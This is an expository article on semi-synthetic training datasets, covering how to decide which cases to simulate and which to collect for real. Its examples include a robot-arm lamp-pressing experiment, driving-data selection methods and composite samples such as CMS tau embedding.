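# Semi-synthetic training data: combining real and simulated samples

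## What a semi-synthetic dataset is

A semi-synthetic dataset is a training set for a machine-learning model that combines real and artificial material, with a reason for which parts are real and which are artificial. For example, in *SARI*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to start from rest, cross a tabletop and turn on a small lamp that could stand in any of six places. They used a computer model of the workspace to produce 180 training runs, covering all six places, in which the arm moves through empty air and stops just short of the switch. A human operator then steered the real arm to record 60 presses of the real switch at only two of the places.

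Moving the arm through empty air involves very little physics, since geometry alone determines whether it reaches the right point without hitting anything. The training data need variety here because each lamp position calls for a different path, and a simulator can generate new paths easily. Pressing the switch is harder to simulate. A spring pushes back and surfaces rub, and a simulator that treats contact as a yes-or-no event leaves out these forces, which determine whether the lamp comes on. A robot that learned the whole task in simulation reached the lamp every time but never turned it on. However, the pressing motion is much the same wherever the lamp stands, so real presses at two positions partly transfer to the other four.

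Real data are samples that people or instruments recorded in the environment where the model will work. Synthetic data are samples produced by a simulator, a renderer (a program that draws images of a three-dimensional scene) or a generative model (a neural network that learns from existing examples to produce new ones). Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe a simulator as a program that encodes how a system behaves, including its randomness, and runs that behaviour forward. The trace from each run is the training data. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses "simulated" only for the output of physics engines and "generated" only for the output of learned models, and counts both as synthetic.

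A region is a group of inputs that share the features that matter, such as "night, wet road" or "gripper touching the switch". Someone has to decide where each region begins and ends. For the lamp, He and colleagues chose a single gripper pose just in front of the switch, defined it relative to the lamp, and used it in all six places. Everything before that pose was one region and everything after it was another.

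The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the distributions of synthetic and real samples. Image recognition researchers often call it domain shift. For an input x with correct answer y, each distribution can be written as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). The factor p(x) describes which inputs occur and what they look like. A simulator can get it wrong by producing images that are too clean or by leaving out night scenes. The factor p(y | x) describes which answer is correct for a given input. Errors in this factor are worse because the model then learns wrong answers.

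For robots, the gap widens as contacts become more numerous and more complex, according to *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025). *Physical AI* traces the gap to four places where a simulator can differ from reality: the consequences of actions, the sensor readings, the starting situations, and the rule for judging whether a run succeeded. For example, a simulator may count a plug insertion as successful because the plug reached the right depth, even though the real plug would fall out again.

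### Three meanings of "difficult"

A case can be difficult because it is hard to simulate, rare in the real data, or hard for the model. These are separate properties, so the rule that real data should cover the difficult cases and synthetic data the rest is ambiguous.

A region is hard to simulate when the simulator's output differs from reality in ways that change the right answer. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, treats contacts as slightly soft, so simulated bodies overlap a little. This is harmless for many tasks, but *Physical AI* points out that when a part must fit into a tight hole, the simulated part can slide in where the real one would jam. A robot that practises on such runs will keep pushing when it should back off and try again. The monograph judges a simulator by whether it reproduces the events that change the correct action.

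Rarity is measured by counting examples and does not depend on the simulator, while difficulty is measured by the model's error rate. Difficulty has at least two causes, which Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. They worked at the self-driving company Waymo on detectors that find vehicles and pedestrians in laser scans. Such a detector may miss a pedestrian in a Halloween costume because its training data included so few of them, and more examples will help. It may also miss a distant car mostly hidden behind another because only a handful of laser points landed on it. Jiang and colleagues argue that more examples of that sort would not help, since the scan lacks the information needed to detect the car. One of their methods therefore looks for objects on which several detectors disagree, then discards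 those beyond 50 metres or with too few laser points. Human labelling of the remaining rare objects, along with others that a density model flagged as unusual, improved detection in the rare subcategories by about 31% over a standard baseline that relied on automatic labels.

The meanings can differ widely, as the example of a car running a red light shows. *RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve a driving model with scenes from the simulator CARLA. It sorts driving into common and easy (a clear road by day), common but hard (night, fog, heavy rain), and rare (a red-light runner, a jaywalker, a sudden cut-in). Real recordings contain very few red-light runners, and nobody can safely stage more of them on a public road. The simulator can produce them on demand, and the right response, braking, is the same in simulation as in reality. The lamp switch is the reverse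 case, because real presses are easy to collect (60 in under twenty minutes) and the simulated ones are misleading.

The red-light runner is thus rare but not especially hard to simulate, while the half-hidden car is hard for the model no matter what data one adds, so they need different remedies. Even when a scene can be simulated, the result may not be faithful, as Xiao and colleagues found. When they mixed their simulated scenes into the training of an existing driving system, its path error in the hard conditions fell by only about 1%. They attributed this to the gap between simulated and real scenes, and got much larger gains after changing the model to allow for it.

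### Whole samples and composite samples

A dataset can combine real and synthetic material at two levels. The more common form pools whole real samples with whole synthetic ones. For example, one training set in *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026) contains 1,000 rendered images and 50 photographs, so its synthetic share, the fraction of samples that are synthetic, is about 95%. The study also trained the same model on the 50 photographs alone, as a real-only baseline for measuring any gain from the synthetic data.

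The lamp dataset also takes this form. Each recording is entirely simulated or entirely real and covers only part of the task. Neither source contains a complete run from rest to lit lamp, so the robot has to join the two halves itself.

A composite sample is part real and part simulated, such as a laser scan of a real street with a simulated car added. The idea is fairly old in computer vision. *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (Nikolenko, 2019) describes Flying Chairs, a 2015 collection of about 22,000 image pairs in which rendered chairs move in front of real backgrounds, made to teach networks to estimate motion between frames. In *DexCanvas* (2025), the real part is 70 hours of motion capture of human hands handling objects. Motion capture records where a hand moves but not how hard it presses, so a physics simulation supplies the contact forces. The simulation then replays the motions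 from slightly altered starting positions, which expands the 70 hours to 7,000.

The real and simulated parts of a composite sample have to match, including in their shadows, positions and forces, which isn't necessary when a dataset pools whole real samples with whole simulated ones. But a composite keeps real surroundings around the simulated element, which a fully rendered image lacks.

Both forms differ from data augmentation, which alters real samples by flipping, cropping or recolouring them. Nikolenko distinguishes augmentation from synthesis, which creates new data, but he admits that some techniques could fit either category.

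### Why people mix them

Cost is usually the first reason for using simulated data. Every real robot recording requires a robot, an operator and time to reset the scene, so costs rise with each one. Simulation costs come mostly from building the scene and running the computers. *Physical AI* cites the developers of GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, who produced 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

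To teach a network to outline objects, someone must label the pixels that belong to each object. Nikolenko shows examples from MS COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which the outlines are rough polygons that miss finer detail. He guesses that correcting them all would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A renderer can produce exact outlines because it places the objects in the scene. It can also produce labels that no person could draw, such as the distance to every pixel or the direction in which each one is moving.

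Some events, such as jaywalking or a robot falling over, are too dangerous to record in quantity. Privacy is another reason to use simulated data, and it matters most in medicine and finance, where hospitals and banks cannot share their records freely. It is also the reason that needs the most care. A simulator based on general knowledge reveals little about any one patient, but a generative model learns from individual records, and Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026) warn in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* that some such models can reproduce the originals exactly.

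Simulators are often not accurate enough to replace real data altogether. Recordings from a real machine reflect its actual friction, slack and delay, including effects that nobody has thought to model. Similarly, Seib, Lange and Wirtz (2020) caution in *Mixing Real and Synthetic Data to Enhance Neural Network Training* that synthetic medical images may misrepresent how certain diseases appear, so a network could do well on artificial scans and miss the disease in real ones.

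### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe this tradeoff in terms of variance and bias. Variance is the part of the error that comes from having too few samples, and it would change with a new set of samples. Bias is the part that remains however many samples one takes.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the average force that presses the lamp switch. The true average is 2.0 newtons, and single presses vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of four real presses is typically off by 0.5/√4 = 0.25 newtons, in either direction. Now suppose the simulated spring is too stiff, so the simulated average is 2.4. The average of ten thousand simulated presses has a random error of only 0.005 newtons, so it will be very close to 2.4 every time. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, which is 0 + 0.0625 for the four real presses and 0.16 plus almost nothing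 for the simulated ones, so the real presses give the better estimate. If the simulated average were off by 0.1 newtons instead of 0.4, its expected squared error would be about 0.01, and the simulator would give the better estimate. Running the simulator for longer changes neither result, because more samples reduce only the variance.

Training a model works in much the same way, with the loss (the measure of error that training drives down) in place of the force. Write L_real for the average loss of a model on real data and L_syn for its average loss on synthetic data, and let w be the synthetic weight, the fraction of the training loss that comes from synthetic samples. On average, training then drives down

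(1 − w) · L_real + w · L_syn = L_real + w · (L_syn − L_real).

The engineer wants L_real, and the second term on the right is the bias. A larger w makes the loss more stable by spreading it over more samples, but it also amplifies the simulator's errors. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) notes that the training criterion on pooled data is generally a biased estimate of the real loss, and that real data is needed to tell whether a given synthetic set will help.

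A small real sample can also be used to measure the bias. *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (2025) describes a method for mobile networks that compares the loss on a few real samples with the loss on simulated ones, and subtracts the difference from the training objective. The corrected objective is unbiased, and most of the training data is still synthetic. However, the real samples used for the correction cannot also be used to tune the simulator.

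The gap varies by region, so the bias does too. For the lamp, L_syn − L_real is small in empty air and large at the switch. He and colleagues used simulation only where the difference was small, which is the clearest justification for a semi-synthetic dataset.

### Older uses of the term

Official statistics used partly synthetic data long before robotics did. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that agencies release artificial survey records in place of confidential ones, and Roderick Little suggested replacing only the sensitive values. Drechsler and Haensch (2024), in *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, date the first application to 1997, when the US Federal Reserve Board replaced monetary values that could identify respondents in its Survey of Consumer Finances. The synthetic file should give roughly the same statistical results as the original while protecting the identities of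 the people in it. It normally has as many records as the original, so it doesn't increase the amount of data. Turner and colleagues would restrict the word "synthetic" to data from a statistical model fitted to individual real records, which would exclude the lamp simulations.

Researchers in causal inference, who estimate the effects of treatments, use the term differently. No one can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so real data never contain the true effect for an individual. Semi-synthetic benchmarks in this field pair real patients with simulated outcomes, so that researchers can check a method's estimates against a known effect. The best-known benchmark draws on the Infant Health and Development Program. According to *Causal-EPIG* (2025), it has 747 real subjects with 25 real characteristics each, and simulated outcomes in which the average treatment effect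 on the treated is exactly 4. More recently, *ICare-DT* (2026) adds simulated treatment responses to real intensive-care records.

The simulated part of these benchmarks is correct by definition, because methods are graded against it, whereas the simulated part of a training set approximates something real and can be wrong. Even for grading methods, the benchmarks have limits. Across 117 benchmark instances, *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) found that conclusions from the semi-simulated ones did not reliably carry over to real datasets.

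## Choosing which cases to simulate and which to collect

For the lamp, the split between what to simulate and what to collect was obvious, since springs and friction are harder to compute than a path through empty air. Most tasks have no obvious split. A driving dataset covers thousands of combinations of weather, light, road layout and traffic, and a simulator may handle some of them well and others badly with no outward sign. Whoever builds the dataset has to find the split by measurement. They first divide the inputs into regions and measure the simulator's error in each one. They then weigh the cost of a real sample against how often the region occurs and how serious a mistake there would be, and spend the budget on that basis.

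### Dividing the inputs into regions

The choice to simulate or collect applies to a whole region of cases, so the simulator should be about equally accurate throughout that region. In robotics, the boundary between regions is often the moment of contact, where the physics changes. He and colleagues put it there for the lamp, and *TDC* (2026), a method for teaching robots to handle objects, also splits every task into free motion and contact.

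In driving, engineers can write regions down as short programs. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) presents a programming language in which a few lines define a family of road scenes, such as one car partly hiding another. A sampler then draws as many random examples as the engineer wants. When nobody can list the regions in advance, an algorithm can group similar scenes. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoScale, a system that turns each driving scene into a vector of numbers and sorts the vectors into 64 clusters.

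Measuring accuracy in finer regions takes more real samples. The standard error of an accuracy estimated from n samples is at most 0.5/√n, or about 7 percentage points with 50 real samples in a region, and 64 regions would need 3,200 samples for that precision. The number of regions may also matter less than one would expect. Ruan and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 clusters and got final driving scores of 85.4, 85.6 and 85.4 out of 100.

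The choice of features that define the regions matters more. AutoScale's vectors describe the road layout and the movements of vehicles and pedestrians, but not weather, light or anything else about how the camera images look. Scenes with the same traffic on a dry road at noon and on a wet road at night would probably land in the same cluster, even if the simulator renders only the dry one well. Regions meant to expose a simulator's errors have to separate cases by the features it may get wrong.

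### Measuring the simulator's error

The most direct way to measure how useful synthetic samples are in a region is to train a model on them and test it on real samples from the same region. The result should be compared with that of a model trained on real data, because a low score alone may only mean that the region is hard.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) made this comparison for image recognition. It trained a standard image classifier on pictures from each of 13 text-to-image generators and tested each version on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The same classifier trained on real photographs reached 73.0% accuracy. Among the generators, the fairly old Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave the best result, 45.5%, and the much newer Qwen gave the worst, 9.9%. However, the Qwen-trained classifier scored 97.9% on new images from Qwen. The four generators with the highest scores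 on synthetic test images all scored about 22% or lower on real ones, so testing only on synthetic images would have led to choosing some of the worst generators.

Engineers should score each region separately. The lamp robot trained only on simulated data always reached the lamp but never switched it on. A single success rate for the whole task would have been zero and would not have shown that the simulated approaches were excellent.

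Training a model for every region can be a lot of work. A simpler check is to feed the same input to the simulator and the real system and compare the results. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares how real and simulated vehicles respond to identical control commands, and measures the gaps in perception and in overall driving behaviour separately. Separate measurements are useful because a simulator with accurate steering but unconvincing images can still train a planner that uses the positions of other cars, though not one that uses camera images. Some simulators also give different results when the same run is repeated. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that this randomness makes the gap harder to measure but isn't part of it, so engineers have to average over several runs.

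Another easy check needs no task labels. An engineer mixes real and synthetic samples from one region, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on unseen samples. With equal numbers of each, 50% means that the classifier found no difference, and 100% means that the two sets hardly overlap. However, the accuracy reflects every difference the classifier finds, including ones that have no bearing on the right answer. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated eight ImageNet classes with four recent image generators and found that a neural network separated the real pictures from the generated ones very easily. If accuracy is close to 100% in every region, it can't be used to rank the regions.

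The classifier can also miss errors that matter. A rendered picture of a gripper touching a switch might look perfect even though the simulated switch has no spring. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which evaluates simulated rain for tests of self-driving perception, therefore examines both whether the gap between simulated and real conditions is measurable and whether it changes the conclusions of the test. The classifier addresses only the first question, so it works best as a quick screen before the train-on-synthetic, test-on-real comparison.

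Some failures on real data are not caused by the simulator. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) trained humanoid robots entirely in simulation, and their skills carried over to unfamiliar real places. Performance on tasks with a lot of contact dropped when the object left the camera's view, because the robot had no sense of touch and therefore no signal that the object was still there. Real recordings from the same cameras would lack that signal too. The paper suggests adding tactile sensors.

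### Cost, frequency and harm

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks sources of robot data by how easily they scale. Real-robot recordings scale worst. Several sources fall between them and simulation, including handheld grippers that people carry into kitchens and offices to record real contact without a robot. So when robot recordings of some cases are too expensive, real data on those cases may still be affordable.

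One can write the quantity to reduce as a sum over regions,

total harm = Σ f_k · h_k · e_k,

where f_k is the share of real-world inputs that fall in region k, h_k is the harm done by one error there, and e_k is the model's error rate on real data from that region. The next unit of money should go wherever it lowers this sum most, and a small pilot study can estimate the reduction for each kind of data.

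Suppose a car's object detector spends 90% of its time in clear daylight, where it errs on 1% of objects, and 5% of its time in rain at night, where it errs on 8%. If an error in night rain does three times as much harm as one in daylight, daylight contributes 0.90 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009 to the expected harm and night rain contributes 0.05 × 0.08 × 3 = 0.012. Night rain therefore deserves more attention, even though daylight is 18 times as common.

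Suppose that $2,000 of labelled night photographs cuts the error on night images from 8% to 6%, while $500 of rendered images cuts it from 8% to 7.8%, both measured on real photographs. The photographs reduce the sum by 0.003, or 0.0015 per $1,000. The rendered images reduce it by 0.0003, or 0.0006 per $1,000. The photographs are the better purchase even though they cost four times as much. If a better renderer had cut the error to 7%, the rendered images would have reduced the sum by 0.0015, or 0.003 per $1,000, and would have been the better purchase. Both returns shrink as data accumulates, so the pilot needs repeating as the dataset grows.

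### The four combinations

Leaving harm aside, the choice depends mainly on whether the simulator is faithful in the region and whether real samples are easy to get.

| | Real samples plentiful or cheap | Real samples scarce or dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator faithful** | Use real data, and simulate for labels that people cannot draw | Simulate |
| **Simulator unfaithful** | Collect real data | Neither source is good enough alone |

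Ordinary daytime driving belongs in the top left, because the fleet records it constantly. The red-light runner belongs in the top right and the lamp switch in the bottom left. The choice between simulating and collecting is easy in these three cells once someone has made the measurements.

The hardest cases are those that are both rare in real data and poorly simulated, and they include many of the situations engineers worry about most. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, observe that rare events and aggressive manoeuvres are sparse in real driving logs and expensive to test, while purely synthetic simulators differ considerably from real driving. Running the simulator for longer only produces more inaccurate data, and waiting for real examples may take years.

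Often the first thing to try is splitting the case into smaller parts. A near-collision on an icy road is rare and hard to simulate as a whole, but a simulator can handle the other cars' movements, which are mostly geometry, and engineers can measure tyre grip on a closed track with no other cars. After the split, the part that is still both rare and badly simulated may be small.

A few real samples can also be used to build or calibrate simulated content, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls real2sim. *WorldContact* (2026) does this for robots that handle objects such as shopping bags. Its developers reconstructed each object as a digital model, calibrated settings such as friction, damping and stiffness against real observations, and then had an AI agent run and check large numbers of simulated manipulations. Using a real sample for calibration improves every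 synthetic sample made afterwards, instead of adding one example to the training set. But calibration can only adjust settings that the simulator has, and a simulator that treats contact as a yes-or-no event has no stiffness to fit.

Simulation can also make real data easier to collect. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a five-fingered robot hand to tighten nuts and drive screws. Simulators model screw threads and touch poorly, and a human operator struggles to steer robot fingers that are built differently from human ones. So the team first trained the hand in a deliberately crude simulation, where the "nut" was a simple block turning on a hinge, with no thread. On the real hand, the operator then moved only the wrist and pressed a button to trigger the learned finger motion, while the robot recorded its joint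 positions and the pressure on its fingertips. The team then trained a new controller on these recordings.

Each controller's score on the screwdriver task was the share of the required turns that the hand completed, over ten trials. The controller transferred directly from simulation averaged 41.6% and never finished the task. Replaying the recorded movements gave 50.8%. The controller trained on 72 real recordings, which used touch and a short memory of recent readings, averaged 95.0%. Its training data contained no simulated samples, but the real recordings were possible because the simulator had produced a good enough finger motion.

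Changing how the robot is controlled can sometimes shrink the gap between simulation and reality as well. *TDC* also generates its contact demonstrations in simulation, for tasks including putting a peg in a hole, wiping a whiteboard and opening a microwave door. Its robots learn how stiff to be in each direction. They stay soft in every direction during free motion, so they meet the object gently without having to switch modes at exactly the right moment. A robot that gives way on contact probably depends less on the exact simulated force. How hard contact is to simulate therefore depends on the task and the controller as well as the physics engine, and it has to be measured for each combination.

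If none of this works, engineers can still keep the system out of the region, for example by not letting a self-driving car operate on ice.

### The SARI experiment in full

SARI, the lamp experiment, is the cleanest test of the idea that real and simulated data should each cover the region they suit. It used a single robot arm with two fixed cameras and one on its wrist. The six lamp positions formed two rows of three, with 25 cm between columns and 15 cm between rows. The real presses came from positions 1 and 3.

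The data contains no indication of whether the robot is in the approach or the press. Two measures allowed a single policy, the network that turns camera images into movements, to join the halves. First, the team made the simulated images resemble the real ones by reconstructing the workspace from photographs with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of small coloured blobs, and then correcting the colours camera by camera.

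The second was to express every movement from the viewpoint of the wrist camera. If p is the gripper's present position, p′ is the commanded position and R is the camera's orientation, the policy learns to output

δp = Rᵀ(p′ − p),

which is the displacement measured along the camera's own axes. Rotations get similar treatment. Every approach ends at the same pose relative to the lamp, so just before contact the camera sees the lamp from the same angle at every position, and the press is the same output everywhere, something like "3 cm forward". Written as joint angles, the same press would be a different set of numbers at each position. This is why presses at two positions can teach the robot anything about the other four.

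The comparison included three other policies that took similar effort to produce. One was trained on 180 simulated runs of the whole task, another on 60 real recordings of the whole task, and a third on both sets, which is ordinary co-training. All four policies started from the same pretrained model and had the same computing budget. Each was tested in ten real trials per lamp position, for a total of 20 trials at the two "seen" positions, which had real recordings, and 40 at the four "unseen" positions, which did not.

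| Training data | Reached lamp, seen | Reached lamp, unseen | Lamp on, seen | Lamp on, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 simulated full tasks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 real full tasks | 100% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Both of the above | 100% | 25% | 55% | 0% |
| SARI: 180 simulated approaches, 60 real presses | 100% | 100% | 50% | 27.5% |

The co-trained policy had simulated approaches to all six positions in its training data, yet it never reached positions 4, 5 or 6. He and colleagues think that the real recordings, which all headed for the same two places, outweighed the more varied simulated ones. The policy trained only on real data behaved similarly, typically driving the arm towards position 1 when the lamp was at position 4. So the real recordings of the easy phase seem to have undone what the simulation had taught. The comparison with SARI is not exact, because SARI also dropped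 the simulated presses, but those can hardly explain why the arm went to the wrong place.

SARI did not make the robot better at pressing. At the seen positions, the robot succeeded half the time, the same as with the policy trained on real data alone. At the unseen positions, the arm always arrived, but its pressing success rates were 40%, 20%, 30% and 20%, on average about half the rate at the seen positions. The 40% was at position 2, which lies between the two seen positions, and He and colleagues suspect that the robot was interpolating there.

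SARI reports a 34.3% cut in real collection time and 27.5% success at unseen placements on its lamp task alone, though its abstract presents both figures as results "across five real-world contact-rich manipulation tasks". The success rate is based on 11 successes in 40 trials, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Collection time for 60 recordings fell from 28.03 to 18.42 minutes, or from about 28 to 18 seconds each, because the operator no longer had to steer the arm across the table. These times exclude the manual work of reconstructing the scene, calibrating the cameras and choosing the pose before contact.

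On the other four tasks, the robot had four trials per position. Success at seen and unseen positions was 87.5% and 81.25% for opening a book, 87.5% and 75% for pressing a larger button, 62.5% and 43.75% for pulling out a tissue, and 50% and 25% for opening a drawer. The spread suggests that real contacts transfer well for some objects and poorly for others. He and colleagues ran the competing methods only on the lamp, so these four tasks have no comparison with a policy trained on real data alone.

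Further tests on the lamp showed that even the "easy" region took work to simulate, because the images were hard to get right even though the geometry of the approach was easy. Over all six positions, SARI succeeded in 35% of trials. Its success rate fell to 18.3% when the reconstructed background had holes, 13.3% with simpler rendering, and 8.3% with simpler rendering and no colour correction.

Movement format also seemed to matter a great deal, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the starting model. Policies that output joint angles or joint speeds failed every trial, even at the seen positions. The version that output movements relative to the gripper succeeded in 35% of trials at seen positions and 20% at unseen ones. That version ran on a different base model, GR00T N1.7, and the joint-based versions also started from different checkpoints.

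The lamp simulation used a crude yes-or-no contact model, so its complete failure is weak evidence against simulated contact in general. But it does show that this simulator was useless for this switch, which was enough to decide the allocation.

### The rival rule: simulate what the model gets wrong

SARI simulates cases wherever the simulator is accurate. In much of the literature on synthetic data, researchers instead find the cases in which the model does badly and generate more of them.

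An early and influential example is Scenic, which Fremont, Yue and colleagues first described in a 2018 technical report. They started with a car detector that did poorly when one car partly hid another. Its training set was 5,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, captured while the game's own software drove around. They replaced 250 of these (5%) with images from a short Scenic program that always places one car behind another. Averaged over eight training runs, precision (the share of the detector's reported boxes that are correct) rose from 62.8% to 68.9% on a test set of overlapping cars and stayed at about 73% on ordinary images. However, the baseline's precision on the overlapping cars varied by about 6 points between runs, as much as the gain.

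They also showed how to generalise from a single mistake, in which the detector reported three cars in an image that contained one. By varying one feature of the scene at a time and testing 150 images of each variant, they traced the error to cars close to the camera, certain car models and certain viewing angles. Replacing 10% of another training set with images of close cars raised precision from 82.9% to 87.4%, but lowered recall, the share of cars that the detector finds, by about one point. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original problem image instead lowered precision to 78.7%. In a longer version of *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) automated the search with samplers that use the results of earlier simulations to steer towards scenes in which the system fails.

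Every training and test image in these detector experiments came from the same game, so the simulator was faithful to the test data. The experiments could therefore show only that more examples of a weak case help when the simulator is accurate.

AutoScale applies the failure rule to real driving data. Ruan and colleagues kept a fixed set of about 85,000 real scenes and chose what to add from a pool of about 364,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic scenes are reconstructions of real recordings in which the car follows a new path and software re-renders the camera images. The system trains a driving model, scores it on a separate calibration set, and looks for synthetic scenes that resemble the calibration scenes it handled badly. The priority of a candidate scene is

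(1 + α) · (1 − s) · similarity,

where s is the model's score on the calibration scene, from 0 to 1, and α is the gain that the system predicts for that cluster. In the first round α is zero everywhere, so a scene that scored 0.2 pulls in similar synthetic data with eight times the weight of a scene that scored 0.9.

In later rounds, the system compares the mixtures it has tried and estimates how much each cluster's score rises when its share of the data grows, assuming that every doubling of the share brings the same gain. It then shifts the budget towards clusters where more data has raised the score, so it can stop adding data to a cluster that never improves. The estimates are rough, explaining about 42% of the variation in score changes for one driving model and 13% for the other.

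The scores below, out of 100, are for a planner called DiffusionDrive. They combine avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and several other measures.

| Training data | Test on 12,146 real scenes | Harder test, mostly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 85,000 real scenes | 84.2 | 27.5 |
| + 50,000 synthetic, chosen at random | 84.9 | 29.5 |
| + 50,000 synthetic, most typical of the real data | 85.3 | 31.0 |
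| + 50,000 synthetic, chosen by AutoScale | 85.6 | 32.4 |
| + 237,000 synthetic, no selection | 85.9 | 32.6 |
| + 100,000 synthetic, chosen by AutoScale | 85.9 | 33.5 |

Targeting saves data, since 100,000 chosen scenes did as well as 237,000 unselected ones. It is less clear how much it improves driving. The advantage over random choice was 0.7 points on real scenes and 2.9 points on the harder test, but the harder test contains 244 real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones rendered with the same technique as the training pool.

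The third row of the table comes closest to a direct comparison of the two rules. Its method favours synthetic scenes that are more typical of the real data than of the synthetic pool, which is a rough form of the fidelity rule. It performed almost as well as AutoScale. Both methods judge similarity by layout and movement alone, so neither could have detected a badly rendered image. The useful mixture also depends on the model. The selections for the two planners shared about 40% of their combined scenes, although swapping them lowered each planner's score by at most 0.3 points.

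Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, extended the failure rule by generating difficult images directly. They trained an image classifier entirely on generated images until its accuracy on a small set of real photographs stopped improving. Then they steered the image generator towards images that left the classifier uncertain, added these to the training set, and continued training. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p over the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each label. An image classified as 50% cat and 50% dog has an entropy of 0.69, and one classified as 99% cat and 1% dog has an entropy of 0.06.

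On the full ImageNet task, 640,000 pictures made this way gave better results than 13 million made in advance. Whether the team generated uncertain pictures directly or selected them from a larger pool, accuracy rose and then fell as they favored more uncertain pictures. They think the most extreme pictures were probably harmful outliers. Entropy does not distinguish pictures that confuse a classifier because they are informative from those that confuse it because they depict the labeled object badly. Even the best version reached only 55.1% accuracy on real photographs, against 82.6% for a model trained on real ones.

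Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also proved that, for a simple linear classifier, choosing hard examples reduces the amount of data needed. In the proof, the label of each example is y = sign(w₀ · x), where w₀ is the true rule, so every label is correct however hard the example is. This assumption may not hold when a simulator is unfaithful.

### When the two rules agree and when they clash

The rules agree when the model fails because it has seen too few examples and the simulator renders those examples correctly. The red-light runner and, inside the game, Scenic's overlapping cars are both such cases. In these cases the failure rule is the better guide, because an engineer who followed only the fidelity rule could generate many easy scenes that teach the model nothing new.

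When the simulator causes a model's failures, simulating more of the failed cases adds synthetic data where the simulator is least accurate. For example, a lamp robot trained in simulation failed only at the switch, because the simulated switch had no spring. Adding more simulated presses would have repeated the same error. If the extra data made the model worse, the next round of testing would find more failures at the switch, and an engineer following the same rule would add still more simulated presses.

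Testing in simulation hides this problem. AutoScale's calibration set consists of 20,000 synthetic scenes drawn from the same pool as its training data. A model that has learned the simulator's mistakes will score well on a test that contains the same mistakes, so the affected region never shows up as a failure. The system uses the same scores to estimate which clusters would benefit from more data, so those estimates miss the region too.

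The two rules are compatible if failures on real data determine which regions need more data, and the simulator's measured error in a region determines whether that data should be real or synthetic. AutoScale could work this way with a real calibration set. Fifty real scenes for each of its 64 clusters would total 3,200, less than 4% of the real data that Ruan and colleagues had. A cluster in which the synthetic images mislead the model would then show little or no gain, and the system would reduce that cluster's share.

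This works only for regions with enough real samples to test on. With ten real examples of a region, the standard error of the measured accuracy can be as large as 16 percentage points, so the test can detect only large simulator failures. In the rarest regions, engineers have to rely on their knowledge of the physics. For example, they can consider whether the right response depends on geometry, which simulators usually model well, or on friction and fine contact, which they often model poorly.

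## Building samples that are part real and part simulated

Engineers can combine real and simulated parts in a single recording, much as they can for the near-collision on ice. To build a composite sample, they keep the parts of a real recording that nobody can simulate well, and replace or add only a part that theory describes accurately.

The builder first chooses the part to simulate, such as the decay of a particle or the shape of a car, and collects real recordings to supply everything else. The builder checks whether the spot for the simulated part is empty in each recording. If a real object is there, the builder removes it and every trace it left. A simulator then produces the new part with a position, speed or timing that fits the recording.

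Next, the builder recomputes how the two parts affect each other. A simulated car blocks laser beams that would otherwise reach the wall behind it, and it should cast a shadow in a camera image. The builder also has to add overlapping signals together. Finally, the builder inspects the join. One good test is to replace a real part with a simulated copy of it, since the result should match the untouched recording.

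The method assumes that the surroundings would have been the same with the inserted part present, apart from effects such as shadows that the builder recomputes. If s is the inserted part and r is everything around it, real pairs follow the distribution p(s) · p(r | s). A composite takes r from recordings made with some other part s₀ in place, or with none, so it follows p(s) · p(r | s₀). The two distributions agree only if the assumption holds, which it does almost perfectly in two cases from physics.

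### Replacing muons with taus

CMS is a large particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Physicists there study Higgs bosons that decay into two tau leptons, which are heavy, short-lived relatives of the electron. Z bosons also decay into tau pairs and are an important source of look-alike events, so they need to know how many of these events to expect and how the events appear in the detector.

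Simulating the whole collision is difficult. In 2017, each crossing of the proton beams produced between 28 and 47 collisions on average, and their debris overlapped. Tau decays are well understood by comparison. Z bosons decay into two muons as often as into two taus, and Higgs bosons very rarely decay into two muons, so recorded muon pairs can stand in for Z decays into taus with almost no Higgs events mixed in. In *An embedding technique to determine ττ backgrounds in proton-proton collision data*, the CMS Collaboration (2019) therefore took recorded collisions with two muons, erased the muons and inserted simulated taus.

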